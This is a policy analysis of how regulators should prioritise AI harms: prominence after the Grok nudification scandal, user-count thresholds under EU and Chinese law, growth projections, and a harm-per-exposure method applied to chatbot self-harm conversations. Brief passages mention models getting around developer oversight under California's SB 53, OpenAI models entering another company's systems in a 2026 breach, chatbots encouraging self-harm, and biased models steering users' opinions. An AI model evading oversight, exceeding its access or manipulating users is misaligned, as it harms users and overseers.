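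In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photos. Grok posted the results publicly. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, including at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, arrived at a higher figure. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the centre checked a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images from an 11-day period, and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualised and 23,000 showed children. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* puts images of children at 0.5% of the sample, so the estimate for children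 rests on about 100 images. It adds that the centre did not assess whether the people shown had consented, which leaves the number of non-consensual images uncertain, though clearly very large.

Regulators acted within days. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and had decided on a full investigation by 9 January, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. Indonesia blocked Grok that weekend and Malaysia followed a day later, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own inquiry later that month.

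EU legislation changed quickly too. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not mention fake-nude apps. In March 2026, after the scandal, the member states and the European Parliament each added a ban. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

The order of events suggests that Grok's prominence set the timing of the EU ban, but governments had not necessarily ignored the problem until then. Britain had already made it a crime in 2025 to create such images or ask someone to create them. The EU also happened to have a suitable bill under negotiation, so adding a ban took much less time than starting a new law. Grok was easier to act against than the earlier apps partly because it was prominent, but also because its images were public and regulators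 knew which company to contact. The police in New Jersey had neither public images nor a known company to contact.

Prominence did point to a serious harm in this case, but it was less useful for deciding what else to do. The bill that banned fake-nude apps also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release on its position in March, lists the areas affected, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and border management. The Commission had proposed a delay before the Grok scandal, so the scandal did not cause it. Even so, the law set an earlier deadline for the ban on fake-nude apps than for the rules covering systems like the Dutch risk model.

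Enforcement has been slower than legislation. Britain's technology secretary said that Ofcom's investigation must not take "months and months", but Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it in October. The Commission's inquiry also had no result by early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asked whether Europe needed new rules or should enforce the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission could have compared those reports with the features X was offering without waiting for Grok to be in the news, and might then have asked about it before the scandal.

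The lesser-known apps have also stayed online despite the public attention. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular fake-nude websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but these sites are a better test of it than Grok because their operators have less of a public reputation to protect. The Commission has started with companies that can keep users from finding these services. It asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026).

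### Models kept inside companies

A frontier model that its developer uses only internally can have almost no prominence, because it has no customers to complain about it and journalists can't try it. If it causes harm inside the company, usually only employees will notice, and the company will have commercial reasons to keep the matter private. Most cases would therefore drop out of the six stages before anyone outside could report them.

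Outsiders learn about such models mostly from the developers and from incidents that spread beyond the company, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Once OpenAI's models had entered another company's systems, people outside OpenAI could notice. If the models had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers, the public might never have heard about it. One such breach shows that a model can do harm before its release, but not how often this happens.

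California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is meant to give the state some of this information. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and report critical safety incidents to the same office.

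These duties give officials a source of information that does not depend on the news, but it is limited. The developer does the assessment and writes the summary. The public can read the framework, which describes the company's procedures, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when it releases the model to others, so a company can use a new model internally without announcing it. Mengesha and colleagues add that the law's incident reporting covers only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control.

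Regulators cannot tell from the amount of press coverage whether an internal model is dangerous or safe. If they wait for public concern, they will usually wait until something has gone wrong.

### The case for following public concern

Public concern deserves some weight even when it is a poor measure of harm, because regulators spend public money and use powers that elected parliaments gave them. Deciding that fake nudes of schoolgirls matter more than an equal financial loss is a moral judgement, and experts have no special authority to make it for everyone else. A regulator that ignores strong public concern may also lose the political support it needs for less popular work.

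This argument applies only to how bad a harm is, though. Voters can reasonably decide that one kind of injury is worse than another, but a vote can't determine how many people a system has injured. Prominence also reflects some citizens' views more than others'. Complaints from benefit claimants, for example, are among the least likely to reach a newspaper. A regulator who wants to respect public opinion could survey a representative sample, including people who have never heard of the systems that make decisions about them.

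Journalists find harms that experts have missed. Allaham and colleagues compared the risks in their 27-country sample with an existing classification based on the policies of governments and AI companies. They had to add 16 categories, including damage to mental health and excessive reliance on AI. Some of these appear in other expert lists, and a risk that a newspaper mentions may turn out to be minor. But reporters have contacts among the people a system affects and do not work for its developer, so they are one of the few independent sources a regulator has.

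Public anger can also lead to action when there is nobody obvious to hold responsible. In the AI Incident Database, Richards and colleagues found that both the developer and the operator were unknown in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a recorded response. Only 48 incidents had a recorded response, so the percentages are rough. Most of the incidents in which neither was known involved deepfakes. The editors had planned to record statements from the companies responsible, but instead recorded what parents, police and legislators did. In a New Jersey case, the first recorded response was a letter from one parent to the others, and the school, the police and the local council then became involved.

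Public attention after a scandal does not last, so it matters how legislators use it. The EU banned the practice whichever system is used, so the ban reaches websites that most voters have never heard of. A rule about chatbots on social networks would have covered Grok but not the older apps. A scandal can therefore influence when parliament acts without determining which systems the law covers. Regulators can similarly follow up cases in the news while reserving part of their testing budget for systems that nobody has complained about.

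## When does the number of users matter?

Reach, the number of people who directly use a system, is different from prominence, though the two are easy to confuse because popular products get a lot of press. A chatbot can be in the news for a month without gaining any users, and millions of people may rely on a translation tool that no journalist mentions.

Many harms, such as those from a tax chatbot's wrong answers, grow in proportion to the number of users. Some others are negligible until a very large number of people use the same model.

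### Small biases in a widely used model

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues looked for risks that exist only because a particular model has many users. The main risk they found was bias, meaning a model's tendency to select or frame information in a particular way. For example, a model might argue against AI regulation whenever somebody asks about it, repeat gender stereotypes in the stories it writes, treat American customs as the normal ones, or mislead people about climate change.

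An assistant that has little effect on each user can still have a large effect on a country if enough people use it. Suppose an assistant's slant changes the vote of one in every 1,000 voters who ask it about a referendum. If 20,000 voters ask, it changes 20 votes, which would almost never affect the result. If 20 million ask, it changes 20,000 votes, which could decide a close referendum.

It also matters that all these people use the same model, because a single assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. If the 20 million voters were spread over twenty assistants with different slants, many of the changed votes would cancel out. The total number of people who use AI is therefore a poor guide to this risk. Röttger and colleagues also count each model's users separately, but their reason is that the AI Act regulates individual models. They leave out the effects of AI use in general,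 such as disruption to the labour market.

Any reasonably capable language model can be biased, so an old, cheap model in a popular app may pose more of this kind of risk than the newest model.

### How to count a model's users

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. Typing a question into a chatbot or uploading a document for analysis counts, but reading an article that a model wrote or receiving email that an AI spam filter has sorted does not. Röttger and colleagues exclude this indirect exposure because nearly every internet user comes across the output of the major models, so including it would make the count useless for distinguishing between them.

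For a website or app with user accounts, their measure is:

*reach = number of registered users who send the model more than N requests in a month*

The minimum number of uses for someone to count as a user, N, is left open. It should be higher than 1, so that somebody who tries a model once doesn't count, but low enough to include casual users. If people can use the service without an account, the operator counts IP addresses instead, which is slightly less accurate because one person may use several.

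Users are harder to count when they reach a model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it. Suppose a supermarket chain builds a recipe assistant on a developer's model, and 3 million customers use it. The developer sees only one API user. Röttger and colleagues write that this undercount is hard to quantify and may at times be substantial. They propose requiring whoever runs an interface to report its users too. The chain would report 3 million users, the developer would report one, and the regulator would add them up.

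Counting one person twice would make the total one too high, which hardly matters. But anyone who uses the same model through two companies' products is also counted twice. Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect of double counting to be negligible, though they give no estimate. The effect could become significant if a developer supplied the same model to makers of phones, office software and search engines.

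Röttger and colleagues reject public figures such as downloads of open models, searches for a model's name, newspaper mentions, likes, academic citations and forum discussions. These would be much easier to collect, but none of them shows how many people in the EU used a particular model last month. A running total of downloads never falls, so it also can't show a regulator when a model has dropped back below a threshold. Download counts don't exist for closed models, and companies could easily manipulate forum posts and social media mentions.

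Survey respondents may know that they use ChatGPT, but they often don't know which model answered them, let alone which version. A regulator would also have to repeat a large survey every month or so to keep the figures current.

User numbers therefore have to come from the companies that offer the models. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows regulators to demand this data. They also say that nobody knows how many such companies there are or how users are divided among them, so they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting any thresholds. They expect the threshold for reporting to be some thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would probably become a concern only at millions of users.

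Counting each version of a model separately can keep a widely used system below a user threshold. Suppose a company divides an assistant's 6 million users evenly among four versions, and each person gets only one. Each version then has 1.5 million users, so none reaches a threshold of 2 million, even if all four share the same bias. Whether a regulator should combine their user counts depends on how different a version has to be before it counts as a new model.

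### Less severe, but probably already happening

Röttger and colleagues judge that risks from wide use are probably less severe than risks from the most advanced abilities. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody make a biological weapon, whereas wide use alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But there is no consensus on how likely the catastrophic risks are, while risks from wide use are "almost certainly materialising right now". These risks arise from ordinary use and don't require anyone to intend harm.

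This judgement is an inference from two facts: models can be biased, and very many people use them. Röttger and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's opinions had changed. It is quite possible that the effect is real but small, or that users get the same slant from newspapers and friends anyway. A regulator could find out more by testing how the most popular models answer questions on a topic such as an election, which would need far fewer tests than examining every model.

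Classifying a popular model as risky helps only if the resulting duties reduce its bias. Röttger and colleagues checked this against the third draft of the EU's code of practice, which sets out what developers of models with systemic risk should do. All four main risk types in that draft concerned advanced abilities, and discrimination and threats to democracy appeared only on a secondary list. Some duties, such as protecting a model from theft, would not reduce bias. Others could help, such as the duty to write reports on a model's risks, which could include the results of bias tests.

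Another objection, raised by Röttger and colleagues, is that covering both kinds of risk would require expertise in both and could strain a regulator's limited resources. This is a serious concern for an EU safety unit with about 40 people.

### User thresholds in EU and Chinese law

At least three sets of rules already use the number of users as a threshold, but they count different things:

| Rules | What they count | Threshold | What follows |
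|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Business users registered in the EU to whom a model is available | 10,000 | The Commission presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market |
| EU Digital Services Act | Average monthly active users of a platform or search engine in the EU | 45 million | The Commission can designate the service as "very large", which brings extra duties |
| Chinese rules on human-like companion services | Users of the service | 1 million registered or 100,000 active in a month | The provider must carry out a safety assessment and send it to the provincial regulator |

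The AI Act's presumption alone does not put a model in the systemic-risk category. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission can put a model there even if its training compute is below the Act's threshold. The factors in that decision include high market impact and the number of registered end-users, though the Act sets no figure for end-users.

The number of business users is a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. If 10,000 three-person accountancy firms use a model, it passes the threshold with 30,000 users. If one bank uses a model in an assistant for its 10 million customers, the model has only one business user. Businesses that download an open model and run it themselves may not register with anyone.

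The Digital Services Act comes much closer to counting people. Its threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, services that pass the threshold take on extra duties only after the Commission designates them. They must then assess the risks they pose to society, pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. They can be fined up to 6% of their global turnover.

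An active user under this law is anyone who uses the service at least once in the period, so asking one question is enough to be counted. Companies calculate the figures themselves. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the European Commission publishes them without endorsing the method. The Commission requires companies to update the figures at least every six months and withdraws a designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

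Any such threshold treats similar services differently. The gaming platform Roblox reported 46.6 million users and became subject to the extra duties. A similar platform with 44 million would have avoided them while exposing nearly as many people to similar risks.

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners and AI counselling, and exclude customer service and work assistants. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must assess such a service before launch, whenever new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches either user threshold. The provider must also assess it if there are risks to national security or the public interest, however few users it has.

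China therefore uses the number of users to decide when to reassess a service, so even a small service gets an initial assessment. The EU's threshold is 450 times China's 100,000 monthly users, although China has about three times as many people. A low threshold is easier to justify for a narrow type of service with a specific risk, in this case emotional dependence, and an assessment report is less work than the EU's yearly audits. The penalties are also light. Latham & Watkins puts the highest fine at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, though the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

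### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The Digital Services Act had a clear number, but legislators wrote it before chatbots like ChatGPT were in wide use. It took the Commission some time to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was:

- April 2025: OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 41.3 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March, up from 11.2 million in the previous period, according to Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*. This is just below the threshold.
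- October 2025: The figure reaches 120.4 million. The Commission confirms that it is assessing the information, as Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, reports.
- April 2026: OpenAI reports about 159 million. Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, writes that the Commission is still assessing the service.
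- 31 August 2026: The Commission designates ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine, on a figure of 159.1 million.
- 30 September 2026: The next six-month period ends with an average of 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.
- January 2027: The extra duties start to apply.

All these figures leave out people who only chat. OpenAI said in October 2025 that its number was "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025). The Digital Services Act covers services that transmit, store or find information for their users, and defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT does this when it looks something up online, but not when it answers from what it learned in training, so OpenAI publishes a count only for search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) calls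 the 159.1 million search users "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU.

The Commission similarly designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because 51.7 million people used Channels, its public broadcasting feature. The count excluded people who only sent private messages.

Search and chat are harder to separate in ChatGPT. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that users no longer have to select a search mode, because the software determines when a question needs the web. The official number of users therefore depends partly on a design choice. If OpenAI made ChatGPT search less often, that number could fall even if just as many people relied on its answers.

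It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election. The law should now apply when somebody asks ChatGPT who the candidates are, but may not apply when that person then discusses whom to vote for. A political bias would probably do more harm in the second conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine are more hopeful, because OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and they think there is a case for treating chat as one of these.

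The designation came just over ten months after OpenAI reported 120.4 million users, and the duties begin more than fourteen months after that report. The reported figure was far above the 45 million threshold, so the user count does not explain the delay. In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* called the numerical case "unambiguous" and identified the definition of a search engine as the open question. It argued that the definition allows results "in any format", so a written answer can count as much as a list of links. Joan Barata, a law scholar whom Jahangir interviewed, doubted that ChatGPT fitted the law's main categories and pointed out that only some of its features are strictly search.

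The other option was to call ChatGPT a platform, like a social network. Stan explains that applying platform law to a chatbot would have implied that the model's answers were somebody else's content. OpenAI might have welcomed that, since platform law usually protects companies from liability for what their users post.

The definition may not explain the whole delay. The American government opposes the EU's enforcement against American companies, and the Commission is a political body that can adjust its pace. Even without that pressure, the Commission would have had to decide how to classify ChatGPT before the number of users mattered. It may now take less time to classify other chatbots. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) predicts that providers of other AI assistants with web search will study the decision closely, since it depended on what the service does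 and not on what the company calls it.

The Chinese rules avoid part of this problem because they are meant for companion services. They may have a similar problem with general assistants, which they exclude unless the assistant provides ongoing emotional interaction. Some people confide in a work assistant every evening, and a regulator can't tell from the number of users alone whether the assistant has become a companion.

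### What user counts miss

A count of users leaves out people who never use a system but are exposed to it, such as the families whom the Dutch tax authority's risk model scored. Röttger and colleagues exclude this indirect exposure for a good reason, but one that applies only to general-purpose models. A welfare agency can count the claimants its software has scored, and a bank can count its loan applications, so a regulator can ask them for the number of people exposed. Röttger and colleagues also set aside models in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids, where a few users could affect a whole city.

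User counts also weight every user equally, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe a few times a month counts as much as a teenager who talks to an AI companion for three hours every night. The Chinese rules partly correct for this by requiring a provider's assessment to cover how long people use the service and how old they are.

The number of users matters for misuse only once a system can help with it. Suppose 50 million people use a general assistant and 2,000 scientists use a biological design tool. One in a million of the assistant's users, or 50 people, want to make a biological weapon, but the assistant can't help them. One of the scientists also wants to make one, and the design tool can help. The assistant has 25,000 times as many users, but only the design tool adds to the danger. If both could help equally, the assistant would be more dangerous because more would-be attackers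 use it.

The people most likely to misuse a model may not appear in the count. Röttger and colleagues leave out individuals who run a model on their own computers for personal use, because there are too few of them to affect a total in the millions. That makes sense for measuring the spread of a bias, but someone planning an attack has good reason to use a private copy, since no company can see what they ask it.

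## Does fast growth justify acting early?

A rule that a regulator starts writing today will take effect in a year or two, when a system's user count may have changed. A service with 5 million users that doubles every six months may therefore deserve attention before one with 10 million that has stopped growing.

Growth can mean four things, which don't always rise together:

- **Users:** more people use the system directly.
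- **Exposure:** the system has more chances to do harm, for example because a bank starts scoring its existing customers as well as new applicants.
- **Ability:** a new version can do more. This can happen without a single new user, as with a model that a company uses only internally.
- **Recorded incidents:** a database gains entries, perhaps only because journalists have become more interested.

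A rising number of incidents can be misleading when use is also growing. Mengesha and colleagues report that the US road safety agency recorded 537 driverless car crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from more than nine to fewer than six even though the number of crashes nearly doubled.

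### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument for acting early comes from David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his 1980 statement of the problem. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time people can see the consequences, control is "costly and slow".

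A technology gets harder to control because people build habits and businesses around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that groups with an interest in keeping the technology then obstruct changes to it. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that late action may not work at all when harms spread from one system to another, even though regulators know more by then.

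Early ignorance is also a reason to hold back, so the dilemma is not simply an argument for early restrictions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. Genus and Stirling list several of his remedies, such as keeping alternative technologies available, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes and preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

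How well the dilemma fits AI depends on who controls the software. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can replace the model for all its users at once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an improved model and other safeguards cut the rate of undesired answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Such a correction is hardly more difficult with 800 million users than with 8 million. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it, so rapid growth is a much stronger reason to act early on open-weight models.

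Companion chatbots fall in between. The company can change the software, but some users will have grown attached to it. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, and the share could well be higher on a service that people join to find a friend.

### What a delay costs

Law usually changes more slowly than technology, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls the "pacing problem". A simple formula shows how much this matters. If use doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months to prepare, then:

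*use when the rule applies = use at the start × 2^(L/d)*

Suppose use doubles every 6 months and the rule takes 18. Use doubles three times in that period, so it is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as high when the rule applies. A regulator who wants the rule in place by the time a service has 40 million users must start work when it has 5 million:

*trigger = target ÷ 2^(L/d) = 40 million ÷ 8 = 5 million*

The factor is very sensitive to both numbers:

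| Use doubles every | 6-month delay | 18-month delay | 36-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 24 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the use during a delay comes near the end. In the 18-month example, the last six months account for four-sevenths of total use. If harm is proportional to use, a regulator who finishes in 12 months instead of 18 prevents more than half of the harm that would have occurred over the 18 months.

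The formula assumes steady doubling, but real products rarely grow so evenly. According to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million that December. The doubling time was about 11 months at the 2024 pace and just over 7 at the 2025 pace. Over an 18-month delay, the number of users would grow by a factor of about 3 at the 2024 pace and 5.5 at the 2025 pace. A regulator who relied on the 2024 pace would have set the trigger about 75% too high.

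Growth also levels off, if only because a product runs out of new people to reach. OpenAI's count of ChatGPT search users in the EU nearly tripled in the six months to September 2025. Two more periods at that rate would have brought it to about a billion, more than twice the EU's population, but the actual figure was 185.6 million.

A regulator who expects steady doubling will prepare for many services that never become large. Suppose ten services reach 5 million users and only two of them go on to 40 million. A regulator who starts preparing at 5 million will do the work for all ten, though only two will need it. That may still be worthwhile if the work is requesting data and drafting a rule, but ten bans would be hard to justify.

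### Separating more harm from more use

The formula also treats every use as equally harmful, but a system can become safer or more dangerous as it spreads. Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for checking this from public data. They say it takes one to two hours per question, so even a small office could use it.

The analyst begins with a precisely worded monitoring question that specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. For driverless cars, the analyst would ask how many crashes with injury or damage occur per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year. This wording prevents somebody from counting injuries one year and near misses the next.

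The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

1. Take the number directly from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. If no such source exists, combine partial sources and proxies.
3. If those are too weak, ask experts for a plausible range.
4. If the range is wider than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, abstain.

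Incident databases supply only a minimum for harm. The weaker of the two estimates determines how much confidence the result deserves.

Dividing harm by exposure shows how dangerous each use is. The direction in which this figure and exposure are moving gives one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Investigate the cause urgently and consider regulation |
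| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Keep monitoring, because safeguards could fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Continue what works; new measures may be unnecessary |

Since the estimates are rough, the analyst gives each one an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means a 95% chance that the true number lies between half and double the estimate. A computer draws thousands of possible values, classifies each combination and reports how often each trajectory comes up. Combinations in which either trend is almost flat count as unclassifiable. The method also moves weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend rises in some draws and falls in others.

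Abstaining from a judgment is a valid result because it shows a regulator which data to demand. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms. Attackers don't announce themselves and failed attacks often go unreported, so nobody knows how many attempts there were.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example concerns conversations in which American users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They compared how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

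They first used a language model to find matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harms each one described. The total was 2 harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. A regulator who saw only those totals might conclude that the danger had grown at least five-thousandfold in a year.

Both matches from 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 from 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers drew out harmful answers, and three reports about general patterns. Two of the pattern reports accounted for almost the entire increase.

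One of them was about chatbot characters that promote harmful behaviour, and it probably explains the 10,000 in the lower figure. The AI Incident Database lists it as a single incident involving "at least 10,000 AI chatbots". The underlying article, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), describes research by the company Graphika. Graphika's *Harmful AI Character Chatbots* reports more than 10,000 chatbots labelled as sexualised minors. A count of chatbots, mostly concerning a different harm, was therefore turned into a count of conversations about self-harm.

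The other was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those users could have received a bad answer, but OpenAI did not say that they all did. The statement is evidence of exposure, which the count included as harm.

Incident records can also lag far behind events. The AI Incident Database dates the case of an 11-year-old Character.AI user to June 2024, but its editors added the entry only in May 2026. News of a remedy can also add to incident counts. One entry in the OECD's database, *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms Among Minors, Prompting Industry Response* (2025), covers new restrictions at Character.AI and new parental controls at OpenAI along with the harms that led to them.

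For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started with the number of weekly American users of all chatbots. They estimated that it rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the proportion of its users who are American. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Finally, they used OpenAI's tests of successive models to assume that chatbots mishandled 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

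| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm: conversations the chatbot mishandled | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Exposure grew faster than harm, so the trajectory is mitigating. With an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the method gives "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. The large unclassifiable share reflects doubt about the direction of the trend. Harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws but rises in about 14%.

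"Mitigating" does not mean that the problem is shrinking. By these estimates, chatbots mishandled 1.6 million more conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

The totals are probably much too high, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If real failures were a tenth as common, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The trend would be the same if the tests overstated failures by the same factor in both years. Exposure is also uncertain, because OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025 and nobody knows whether it held in early 2024.

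Annual totals also don't show changes within each year, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Their inputs imply about 31,000 mishandled conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. Harm must have risen steeply until mid-2025 and then dropped as better models arrived. A regulator who looked only at the growth in users would have missed that drop.

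The result may not hold for companion chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues applied ChatGPT's figures to every service, but most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who especially like services built around fictional characters. The researchers suggest separate studies of teenagers and of those services.

### Companion chatbots in late 2026

Character.AI, the largest of these services, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families then sued, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. In November 2025 the company began blocking under-18s from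 chatting with its characters, and in October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy. Koebler writes that the company partly blamed legal costs but admitted that the business was unsustainable even without them.

The service itself is likely to survive. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer has bid more than $32 million and will keep the platform running. Adult users would keep their characters and chat histories, but under-18s' accounts would not pass to the buyer. A court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

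Legislators have meanwhile moved quickly by their own standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). All twelve require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, detect signs of suicidal thinking, and refer users who show them to help. Three are in force, and nine take effect in 2027.

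New York has since gone further. From 1 January 2027, it will ban a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features in conversations with children, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging secrecy (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A policy analyst told Levy that several categories are vague, which could make the law hard to enforce. California's new laws limit chatbot sessions and require chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

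The harm to the 11-year-old dates from June 2024, about two and a half years before most of these laws take effect. If Character.AI had kept growing at its 2024–25 pace, it would have had about 90 million monthly users by the time they do. But the sale covers 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The projection was clearly wrong, although the figures can't show how many people left because accounts and monthly users are different measures.

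The laws are still useful because they cover a type of product, so they will apply to the new owner and to competitors. Some also apply to any chatbot that simulates human conversation, which matters because teenagers who leave a companion service can confide in a general assistant instead. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had hurt children.

### Does growth predict harm?

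Character.AI grew fast and, if the families are right, did serious harm. But its growth was a poor guide to its future size, and other systems have done serious harm without growing fast.

Facial recognition has spread slowly through American police forces. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 54 of 268 cities used it in 2020. They estimate that about 27% of jurisdictions did in 2024 and 32% in 2025, though the 2025 figure could be anywhere from 25% to 56%. By the end of 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union had documented ten wrongful arrests after mistaken matches. The real number is probably much higher, because these are only the cases that reached a court or the press. Mengesha and colleagues abstained from judging whether harm was rising faster than use because they could not tell.

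Adoption may also be the wrong thing to track here, because exposure can grow much faster than adoption. Police searches on one commercial facial recognition service doubled between 2023 and 2024. Forces that already have the software can search twice as often without any new force adopting it.

Robodebt grew in a single step in September 2016, when the Australian welfare department switched to mass letters. A regulator watching for steady growth would have seen little afterwards, even as unlawful debts kept accumulating. Government systems often grow this way because an agency can apply new software to everyone in its records at once, so the growth may be over by the time it appears in the figures.

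A fair test of whether growth predicts harm would select fast- and slow-growing systems at launch and follow both groups for several years, rather than start from known scandals. Even without such a test, growth in use is a weak criterion on its own because it only multiplies the harm a system already does.

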